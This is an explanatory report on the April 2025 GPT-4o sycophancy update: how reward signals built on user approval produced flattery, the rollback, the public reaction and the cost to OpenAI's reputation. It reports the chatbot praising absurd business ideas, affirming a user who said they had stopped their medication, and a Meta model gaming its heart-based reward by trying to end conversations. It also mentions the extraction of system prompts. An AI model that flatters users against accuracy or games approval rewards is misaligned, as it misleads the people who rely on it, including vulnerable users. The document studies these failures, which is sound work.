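# The April 2025 GPT-4o Sycophancy Rollback and Its Cost to OpenAI's Reputation

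## What is sycophancy in a chatbot, and how could it cost a company?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, through praise, agreement or validation, at the expense of accuracy or candor. It became a public controversy in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. Most research on sycophancy concerns errors and harm to users, but a company might also lose something when its customers notice the flattery. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* that AI companies could suffer legally and financially if users stop trusting chatbots to be candid. The ChatGPT update is one case for testing that possibility.

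### Praise, agreement and validation

In ordinary English, a sycophant is servile, insincere and out for personal gain. Only part of that meaning applies to a chatbot, because here the word describes a pattern in a model's answers and implies no motive. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces this pattern to training data, training objectives and design choices that favor agreement with the user.

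The simplest form of sycophancy is praise. A programmer asks a routine technical question, and the chatbot opens its reply by calling the question beautiful, or by saying that such a question separates people who truly understand the subject from people who merely know it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found complaints on Reddit about such openings.

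A chatbot can be sycophantic by agreeing with a user's claims and judgments or by validating their feelings and choices. In an example of agreement from Du and colleagues, a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the chatbot confirms it. In an example of validation, a user writes that a colleague has made them furious enough to scream, and the chatbot replies that they are absolutely right to be that angry. The chatbot states no false fact in this reply, but it intensifies the user's anger without asking what happened.

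A single answer can combine praise with false agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model that calls the user brilliant and then gives 5 as its own answer. To test whether the two behaviors share a cause, they compared the average internal activity of several openly available models when each behavior was present and when it was absent. Adding the difference for one behavior back into a model's processing made that behavior more common and left the other nearly unchanged. A developer could therefore remove the compliments without reducing the false agreement.

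*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), counts an answer as sycophantic only when it endorses something that called for correction, qualification or resistance. By this definition, a chatbot that confirms a true statement is not being sycophantic.

The distinction between visible and hidden sycophancy matters more to a company's reputation than any of these. Users recognize visible sycophancy as flattery or agreement, but they mistake hidden sycophancy for an honest judgment. Stock praise is easy to spot because the chatbot gives it whatever the user writes. Quiet agreement is harder to spot, and some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied caught it only by testing the chatbot, such as by submitting business ideas they knew were bad and watching it approve them.

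Many people don't test a chatbot for sycophancy, and they may not notice it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students repaired faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one built to endorse their mistaken ideas and one built to correct them. The students did significantly worse with the endorsing chatbot, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent said they had noticed no difference. The sample was small, and the chatbots differed only in agreement, without added flattery that might have made the sycophancy easier to spot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a similar result in a different setting. Participants described a sycophantic AI as objective or unbiased in 7 percent of their written reflections, compared with 8 percent for a non-sycophantic one,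 and the difference was not statistically significant.

### How training can reward flattery

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The model first learns from example answers, written by people or by existing models, that show what a good reply looks like. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes several responses to a prompt, the system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

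Each source of scores is a reward signal. OpenAI uses several at once to score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

A hypothetical example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 9. If accuracy makes up 80 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 8.2 to 5.0. If accuracy makes up only 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.0 to 6.6, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

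Human approval is an attractive training signal because most conversations have no single correct answer. No program can check whether a condolence letter is kind or career advice is wise, but a person can say which of two versions they prefer. Developers pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model to predict their choices. That model can score any number of new answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Users of a public chatbot also give feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

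People may approve of answers for reasons other than quality. A user who holds a false belief may rate an answer that confirms it above one that corrects it, even in good faith. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI, but cautions that what people say they want may differ from what they prefer in use.

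After training, companies usually measure user approval again with an A/B test, in which they give some users a new version of a product, leave others on the old one, and compare the two groups' ratings and behavior. For ChatGPT, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. A model that pleases people by flattering them can do well on all of these measures.

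### What researchers knew before and after April 2025

Anthropic, a rival developer, had published evidence of the problem well before the ChatGPT update. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that models trained on human feedback tended to repeat users' stated views back to them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It also showed, from 15,000 human comparisons, that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

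Myra Cheng and colleagues later widened the subject beyond factual error by introducing social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. According to the summary of that work in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), eleven models protected the user's self-image an average of 45 percentage points more than human respondents did. In 48 percent of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user had taken.

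In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) examine how a mild human preference for agreement could produce a strongly sycophantic model. They start from a standard description of reinforcement learning, in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Sycophancy rises when answers that endorse a user's false belief tend to get the larger multipliers.

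Suppose a model endorses a certain false belief 30 percent of the time, and every endorsing answer scores half a point above every correcting one. With β at 1, the rate rises to about 41 percent. With β at 4, it rises to 76 percent, even though the raters' bias is the same. The effect nearly disappears when the original model almost always gives the correct answer, because training has few endorsing answers to multiply.

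Researchers disagree about how strongly people prefer agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three collections of human judgments. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and 1.5 in a collection that samples raters from five countries. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter.

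But the exceptions matter for a product like ChatGPT. When users made unfounded moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country raters leaned slightly against it. Of the three groups, the Chatbot Arena voters are the most like people pressing a thumbs-up button, because they were ordinary users choosing what they liked. Even a weak average preference can make a model strongly sycophantic if training optimizes for it hard enough.

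Sycophancy has sources besides human feedback. The same study found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Chatbots that store information about their users may therefore become more agreeable after training.

### GPT-4o's place in ChatGPT

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and kept changing it under the same name. OpenAI reported that by 2 May 2025 it had released five major updates aimed at the model's personality and helpfulness, each involving new post-training. Users didn't have to install these updates, so the way ChatGPT replied to them could change from one day to the next.

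In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation of the April update, OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week and acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit them all. A specialist product might have tried a change in tone on a few thousand customers, but this one reached people who used ChatGPT for code, school essays and advice about their marriages.

### Where a brand cost could show

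A brand cost is a loss of users, revenue, trust or legal goodwill that a company suffers because people think worse of it. The term excludes engineering time spent repairing a faulty product, and mockery that changes nobody's behavior or opinion for long.

Complaints and press coverage come first, usually within hours. They show that people noticed and what annoyed them. But they take little effort to produce, and a customer who posts a scathing screenshot may still use the product that evening.

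Use and payment are more direct measures, because OpenAI would have lost current or future revenue if people had visited less, canceled subscriptions or declined to sign up. But ChatGPT was growing quickly for other reasons, which could hide such losses. Entrepreneur noted that OpenAI had reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025, and the figure was 500 million at the end of March. If half a million offended users had left, that total would have fallen by a tenth of one percent, too little to show in the rounded published figures.

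Opinion surveys can detect a loss of trust in OpenAI among people who keep using ChatGPT for convenience. To link that loss to one event, pollsters need to have asked the same question shortly before and after it. Rivals' growth can also indicate damage, because some customers who leave one chatbot will switch to another. But a rival can also grow by releasing a better model, so its growth alone is weak evidence.

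Lawsuits and regulation take longer to affect a company, and they are where hidden sycophancy is most likely to surface. A user who laughs at absurd praise has suffered little, but one who trusted a chatbot's endorsement of a dangerous decision may have grounds to sue months or years later. Legal expenses overlap only partly with the loss of reputation, because courts award damages for harm rather than unpopularity. A poor reputation can still encourage plaintiffs and make regulators less patient.

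If a company is listed on a stock exchange, analysts can also compare the movement of its shares in the days after the news with that of the wider market, and treat the difference as investors' estimate of the damage. They could not do this for OpenAI, which was privately held in April 2025. Its value came from funding rounds, in which a small number of investors agree on a price with the company. On 31 March, OpenAI announced in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) that it had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, which includes the new money. Fortune (2025) named SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, as the lead investor and gave the previous valuation, from October 2024, as $157 billion. The $300 billion price predated the flattering update by more than three weeks, so it could not reflect any reaction to it. Any later funding round would reflect that reaction together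 with everything else that had happened to the company in the meantime.

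## What happened between 24 April and 2 May 2025, and who objected?

OpenAI began releasing the April update to ChatGPT users on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished on Friday. It planned no formal announcement because, it later explained, it expected the change to be fairly subtle. But on Friday its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality."

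OpenAI published few other details. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) began as a short news item on Saturday, when the outlet could find no official changelog. OpenAI had described changes to how ChatGPT saved memories about users, better performance in science and mathematics, and conversations that moved more actively toward a useful result, but it had not mentioned praise.

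### The first weekend

Altman first answered a complaint on Friday, the same day he announced the improvement. An X user wrote that the model had been feeling "very yes-man like lately," and Altman agreed and promised to fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). He replied, "yeah it glazes too much," using slang for extravagant praise.

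The user's word "lately" suggests that the problem began before the update. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, notes that people had called GPT-4o too agreeable before 25 April. Some of the anger that weekend had therefore built up over earlier versions.

On Saturday, users began to share screenshots widely. In one, from the X account @nptacek, ChatGPT told the user that they weren't just cooking, they were "grilling on the surface of the sun." Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism, *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, reported that another user wrote "Oh God, please stop this" after ChatGPT praised them for saying something "deep as hell."

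By Sunday people were joking about the update and looking for ways around it. The X user @\_\_\_frye told ChatGPT that it was being sycophantic, and it replied with more compliments, including praise for noticing the sycophancy. A Reddit user published an instruction for ChatGPT's memory to make it "go cold." On OpenAI's developer forum, the opening post of *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?* collected six complaints that had risen to the top of Reddit within 12 hours. One Reddit user wrote that in fewer than six messages ChatGPT had accepted them as a prophet sent by God, and another asked whether it was "love bombing" them.

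Altman posted again late on Sunday, about 48 hours after his announcement, according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*. He wrote that the last couple of GPT-4o updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying," although he thought some parts of it were very good. He promised some fixes that day and others during the week, and said OpenAI would eventually share what it had learned. He also agreed that the company would need to offer more than one personality.

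OpenAI's staff spent the weekend watching early usage and user feedback. The company later wrote that by Sunday they could see the model wasn't behaving as they had expected.

### The system prompt and the rollback

OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It made the change late on Sunday night to reduce the flattery while it prepared to withdraw the update. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes because doing so doesn't require retraining the model.

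The public learned the wording of the prompt change from people outside OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked whether anyone had captured the prompt before and after the change, and found that @elder_plinius, an X user known for getting chatbots to break their rules, had both versions. The old prompt told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation and to "try to match the user's vibe." OpenAI replaced that passage with an instruction to engage "warmly yet honestly," to be direct, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

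The fault came from training, and the new prompt was a stopgap, but for a few days the old prompt's wording looked like the cause. On Monday Aidan McLaughlin, who designs model behavior at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. On Wednesday Willison wrote that he had decided to blame the line about matching vibes, since OpenAI had not denied it. He later added a correction to his earlier post because OpenAI had confirmed that the line was not the cause, and other observers had pointed out that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

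Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that a stopgap would have limited effect. In a comment reported by The Decoder, he said that once a company has trained a model to be sycophantic, the behavior is part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and an instruction can't simply switch it off.

On Monday, 28 April, OpenAI began replacing the model itself. The fullest account of that day is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters to find out what had gone wrong. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled thinking that they had to solve the problem "frickin' quickly."

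The replacement took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. Altman announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would get the older model later that day. Everyone was on the older version by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. A paying user who received the update on the first day could have had it for five days, with the softened prompt for the last two.

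Accounts differ about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names a GPT-4o model dated November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries name the March version, which OpenAI called GG internally, and say the company kept it to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. Their account is more credible because it rests on interviews inside the company and gives a reason for the choice. If they are right, the rollback was less complete than it sounded, because the March version was one of the last couple of updates that Altman had complained about.

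The change was still noticeable. After the rollback, CNN reporter Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). It entertained the idea as a metaphor, then told her there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity. One question can't measure a model's sycophancy, but the answer was very different from the one the self-described prophet on Reddit had received.

OpenAI published its first postmortem on Tuesday, 29 April. The company called the withdrawn model "overly flattering or agreeable," said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and thanked the people who had spoken up. On Friday, 2 May, it published a much longer postmortem, which gave the dates of the release and withdrawal and disclosed that some of the company's own testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off. When Altman shared the second postmortem, he admitted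 that OpenAI had "missed the mark."

OpenAI's description of the fault grew more serious over those days. On Sunday Altman called the personality annoying. On Tuesday the company wrote that sycophantic conversations could be unsettling and cause distress. By Friday it said that the update had validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive acts, and that such behavior could raise safety concerns, including for mental health. Many of the conversations users posted in the meantime were funny, but a few were alarming.

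### From a soggy cereal cafe to stopping medication

In the mildest of the well-known examples, a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report the exchange without naming the user, describe the question as mocking. A Reddit user presented a plan to sell literal shit on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan genius and explained that the product was really "a feeling." According to the post's title, ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000. Willison, who called this his favorite example, linked to the prompt so that others could see how the user had set it up. Both users were checking whether any idea was bad enough for ChatGPT to reject.

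Josh Whiton, who calls himself an AI philosopher, sent ChatGPT a message full of spelling and grammar mistakes and asked it to estimate his IQ. It estimated 130 to 145 and added that comparing him with most people almost insulted the quality of his mind. Goedecke reports in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that GPT-4o answered 130 or 135 no matter who asked. If so, the estimate depended very little on what the user had written.

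The X account @fabianstelzer posted a variation on the trolley problem, a moral puzzle about choosing whom a runaway vehicle will hit. The user claimed to have saved a toaster by diverting the trolley into three cows and two cats. ChatGPT replied that the user had valued the toaster more than the animals and that this was not "wrong," only "revealing." The scenario was invented, but a summary could easily obscure that. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* refers to reassurance for users who said they had harmed animals.

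The exchange that worried people most came from @AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticizes AI companies. On Monday, 28 April, it posted a screenshot of a message to ChatGPT from someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing that relatives had sent radio signals through the walls. These are possible signs of psychosis. ChatGPT thanked the user for their trust, congratulated them on taking control of their life and said it was proud of them. VentureBeat (2025) described the message as an example prompt, so the account most likely wrote it as a test. People left out that detail as they shared the screenshot. Stokel-Walker's newspaper column, *How an embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT*, presented the response as ChatGPT's reported reply to a user who claimed to have done these things.

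A similar post on Reddit may have been sincere. The user wrote that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication, replying, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Nobody has established whether the user had stopped. OpenAI declined to comment on the case when the BBC asked about it, Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

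Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued over a longer conversation of the same kind, and the site frontpage preserves a copy of their thread. A user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their antipsychotic medication and heard what felt like the voice of God. ChatGPT called the moment powerful and advised the user to stay grounded. Later, when the user described a dangerous plan, it repeatedly told them to stop and call the emergency services. One commenter said this proved that the alarming screenshot was misleading. Another replied that ChatGPT had changed course only after heavy prompting. The user had asked why it hadn't told them to see a doctor and what had changed in its programming, and the commenter doubted that anyone in a psychotic break would ask that. The questions do suggest that the user was testing ChatGPT.

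Such tests are still evidence about the model, because ChatGPT could not reliably distinguish an invented delusion from a real one and would probably have replied similarly to someone who was sincere. In another test, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them. These screenshots can't establish how often people in real distress got such answers.

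Most accounts of sincere users come from people who know them. A Reddit user said a friend had asked ChatGPT for help with a relationship and was now being told that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. A commenter in the Hacker News thread described an acquaintance in a rapidly worsening psychotic episode who spent much of the day talking to ChatGPT. The commenter had read the conversations and said they were grim, even after the rollback. These are anecdotes from strangers, but they describe people who took the flattery for honest judgment and had no reason to post it as a joke.

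### Irritation, manipulation and mental health

Most ordinary users objected because ChatGPT had become irritating and less useful. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that some Reddit users thought such an agreeable assistant was almost useless. One Hacker News commenter found the new ChatGPT extremely annoying for job interview preparation, where a candidate needs to hear which answers are weak. Another X user, @signulll, said that it ignored the custom instructions people write to control its style. @signulll also shared a message from a sister with no technical background, who was finding it hard to keep trusting ChatGPT. Her loss of trust is closer to harm to OpenAI's brand than online jokes are, though it is the reaction of one person.

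People inside the AI industry were more worried about manipulation. Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023 during the board's dispute with Altman, wrote that companies were ordering their models to be "a people pleaser at all costs," which he called dangerous. He thought any developer who shaped a chatbot's personality with A/B tests would end up with the same problem, and he said Microsoft's Copilot had it too. If customers had accepted that argument, they would have had little reason to leave OpenAI for a rival.

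Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, shared a Reddit post that accused OpenAI of psychologically manipulating its users, and added that people didn't talk enough about AI's "manipulation risks." He had a commercial interest in the subject, because Hugging Face distributes openly available models and the post urged readers to run AI on their own computers. VentureBeat similarly suggested that companies might prefer models they could host and adjust themselves to a supplier whose product could change overnight, but it didn't name a company that had switched.

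Some users believed that OpenAI had flattered them on purpose. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user rejected the first postmortem's language of personality and intuition. "That's manipulation," the user wrote, arguing that OpenAI wanted people to talk longer, grow dependent and eventually pay. Others compared the update with video feeds that social media companies had tuned to hold attention.

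Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, also blamed the company's incentives. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) quotes his charge that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement" and would produce increasingly misaligned models, which would pursue goals their makers and users did not want. He was less troubled by the April model, whose flattery was easy to see, than by what a more capable model might do if trained the same way.

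Journalists increasingly treated the story as a health issue. Early headlines had focused on yes-men and glazing, but on 30 April Griffin (2025), in *ChatGPT cancels latest update after it became 'dangerously sycophantic'*, reported in The Independent that ChatGPT had encouraged people to stop important medical treatment. Two weeks later Winecoff (2025), in *Artificial Sweeteners*, argued that Altman's word "annoying" made a potentially serious risk sound like excessive cheerfulness. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported for Fortune that experts saw no easy way to stop chatbots from being sycophantic.

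A few observers thought the uproar might help OpenAI. Stokel-Walker suggested the alarm drew attention to how heavily people had come to rely on ChatGPT. On Hacker News, one commenter called the affair a publicity stunt, and others replied that a company growing so fast had no need to damage its own reputation. The evidence favors the second group, since OpenAI's staff spent a weekend and a Monday trying to end the publicity. Hill and Valentino-DeVries called the episode an "embarrassing reputational stumble."

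### Users who liked it, or barely noticed

Not everyone wanted the old ChatGPT back. One Hacker News commenter enjoyed the new manner while planning a Dungeons & Dragons campaign, where encouragement mattered more than an accurate verdict. A user on OpenAI's forum thought GPT-4o had changed little except to become chattier, and said its settings could fix that. When OpenAI announced the rollback, some people on X replied that they had liked the flattery. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* found it concerning that "lots of users" seemed to like it.

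Another commenter on Hacker News wrote that the update felt good at first, but after a while the witty phrasing seemed placating and their trust in the model dropped sharply. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, had compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original in taste tests and then failed with the public. In remarks quoted by Fortune, she guessed that users prefer a flattering answer when they see it once beside a plainer one, but come to hate flattery when every answer contains it.

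### How many people objected?

Know Your Meme recorded how many people viewed, liked or upvoted the best-known posts in their first days.

| Posted | Post | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Altman announces the update | 3.3 million views and 23,000 likes in three days |
| 25 April | Altman admits that it "glazes too much" | 1.1 million views and 4,000 likes in three days |
| 26 April | Reddit screenshot of an overfamiliar reply | 26,000 upvotes in two days |
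| 26 April | @nptacek's "surface of the sun" screenshot | 7,000 likes in a day |
| 27 April | @Andr3jH's joke based on the film *I, Robot* | 21,000 likes in a day |
| 27 April | @\_\_\_frye's attempt to confront ChatGPT | 18,000 likes in a day |
| 27 April | @AlignDeez's joke about an intimate photograph | 7,000 likes in a day |
| 27 April | Altman calls the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" | 1.9 million views and 19,000 likes in a day |

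The five user posts drew about 79,000 likes and upvotes in total. Even if each came from a different person, that is roughly one in 6,300 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. Altman's announcement reached a larger audience, but its 3.3 million views equal less than 1 percent of the number of weekly users, and some of those views must have come from repeat viewers or people who never used ChatGPT.

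Discussion on specialist forums was lively but small. The Hacker News thread about the first postmortem collected 557 points, the site's measure of readers' approval. News coverage reached a much wider audience. At least a dozen outlets reported the story between 26 April and 6 May. Most of them wrote mainly about technology, but they also included the BBC, CNN and The Independent. By 30 April, several journalists had contacted Willison for help with articles.

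These numbers are a minimum measure of the reaction, because annoyed people often say nothing. If one user in a hundred had found ChatGPT unbearable that weekend, that would have been five million people, and almost none of them would appear in the table.

The people who did post were not typical users. A later article in The Decoder described users of Reddit's OpenAI section as highly engaged and technically skilled, whereas most people who use ChatGPT never look at its model menu or settings. Goedecke made the same point about developers on Twitter (now X). He found it plausible that the average user loved the validation, and suspected that engineers had objected because the flattery was too crude to fool them. He noted that only OpenAI could know how everyone else had reacted to the personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give his suspicion some support, reporting that people in the company's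 pre-launch trials had preferred the update, while the "most vocal users" hated it.

By Sunday, OpenAI had evidence beyond posts on X, since its staff were also monitoring usage and feedback from the whole user base. But it published no figures from that weekend, so outsiders can't tell whether ratings fell or whether the company acted mainly on the public complaints.

Counting complaints also leaves out the people who believed the flattery and so didn't complain. In March, before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received a series of puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. When the April update arrived, Connor Leahy, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, noticed that strangers were sending him at least ten times as many universal theories of intelligence and consciousness as usual,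 though he called his count purely anecdotal.

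## Why did the update flatter users, and why did testing let it through?

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in the second postmortem, a week after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI, engineers had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. Together, they made training reward agreement more strongly. Testing did not prevent the release, partly because the most influential test measured the same user approval that training had rewarded.

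### Several changes at once

OpenAI builds an update from many small changes to training. Engineers often test these separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it for launch. For the April update, they tried to make better use of user feedback and memory and to add fresher data, among other changes. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

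OpenAI singled out a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company said its primary reward signal had previously held sycophancy in check, and it believed the changes together had weakened that signal's influence. It didn't disclose what the primary signal measured or how fresher data could have weakened it.

Memory is the least certain part of the explanation. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's stored information about a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a general effect. Willison, who was already suspicious of the feature, thought memory might have contributed but was not definitely the cause. It could have contributed independently of the reward signals, for example by letting the chatbot praise an unfinished novel that the user had mentioned in an earlier chat. Like the user profiles in the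 Meta study of human preferences, stored memories affect a model's answers after training has ended, so rebalancing the reward signals wouldn't necessarily remove their effect.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a user furious with their manager writes a resignation letter at midnight and asks ChatGPT whether to send it. ChatGPT could answer candidly and advise waiting until morning, or it could flatter the user by calling the letter courageous and telling them to send it now. The scores below are invented.

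The primary signal gives the candid answer 8 out of 10 and the flattering answer 6. A second signal, which predicts user ratings, gives them 5 and 9. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's weighted average is higher by 2(1 − w) − 4w, or 2 − 6w.

That lead disappears when w reaches one third. The primary signal then still has twice the weight of user ratings, but it separates the two answers by only two points, while the ratings separate them by four. A signal's influence depends on how far apart it scores the answers as well as on its weight.

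Now suppose user ratings are set at 25 percent and another change makes the primary signal slightly worse at detecting flattery, so that it gives the flattering answer 7 instead of 6.

| Invented training setup | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 8.00 | 6.00 | Candid |
| User ratings at 25 percent | 7.25 | 6.75 | Candid |
| Weaker primary signal, no user ratings | 8.00 | 7.00 | Candid |
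| Weaker primary signal and user ratings at 25 percent | 7.25 | 7.50 | Flattering |
| Original primary signal, user ratings at 40 percent | 6.80 | 7.20 | Flattering |

The flattering answer wins only when both changes are made to the same model, so an engineer who tested either one alone would have seen the candid answer win and approved the change.

Training can magnify even a quarter-point lead. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, β measures how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. With β at 4, a model that originally gives the flattering answer 30 percent of the time would give it about 5 percent of the time if engineers added only the user ratings, and about 54 percent if they made both changes.

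### GPT-4o had learned from its users before April

The new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably doesn't explain all of the flattery, because GPT-4o was already flattering people before the April update. Altman complained about the last couple of versions, and the puzzling emails from captivated users arrived in March.

The two postmortems also describe the thumbs data differently. In the first, OpenAI presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. In the second, it called this feedback an additional reward signal that the update had introduced. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. Both descriptions could be true if, for instance, OpenAI had used ratings to choose example answers for an earlier version and then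 turned them into a direct score for this one. OpenAI hasn't said whether it did that.

The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization." ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and researchers trained GPT-4o on their choices. Low (2025) reposted the article as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

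People who worked on the early versions said that heavy training of this kind had barely improved results on internal tests of science or reasoning. But those versions did far better than expected on LM Arena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a public site for comparing AI models. Internal dashboards also showed a jump in ChatGPT's daily users, which one of the people who worked on the versions called a "'wow' bump." Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

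According to a February 2026 Journal article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, the March version was still sycophantic after OpenAI restored it. Most likely, GPT-4o had been learning from user approval for months, and the April update added a second measure of approval. This is an inference, since the reporters' sources don't give the weight of either measure, but it fits the order of events better than the idea that a single change in April caused the problem.

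### What more weight on approval did at Meta

In an ablation, engineers retrain a model with one ingredient removed or changed, then compare the results. OpenAI published no ablations for the April update. The closest public equivalent comes from Meta.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much their training rewarded user approval. They measured approval by the heart emoji that Meta AI chatbot users can attach to an answer. Only about one answer in a thousand received a heart. The researchers trained a second model on a million examples to predict which answers would get one, and used its predictions as a reward. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight for hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then gave each version to real users, who sent it at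 least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The answers grew more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. People often send a heart as they finish a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. As a result, with the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes tried to end conversations that were still going on. When one user typed gibberish, it replied with one farewell after another.

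In *Lecture 9* of an online course on post-training, Lambert treats the April update as a case of the same general failure, over-optimization. Developers choose a measure that usually accompanies good answers, then train on it so hard that the model learns to raise the measure without improving the answers. Meta could detect the repeated goodbyes by counting a word. Undeserved agreement is harder to count because the same sentence can be honest in one conversation and sycophantic in another.

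Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People want warmth in those conversations, and there is no correct answer that could be used to penalize a model for giving too much of it. OpenAI acknowledged in its second postmortem that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

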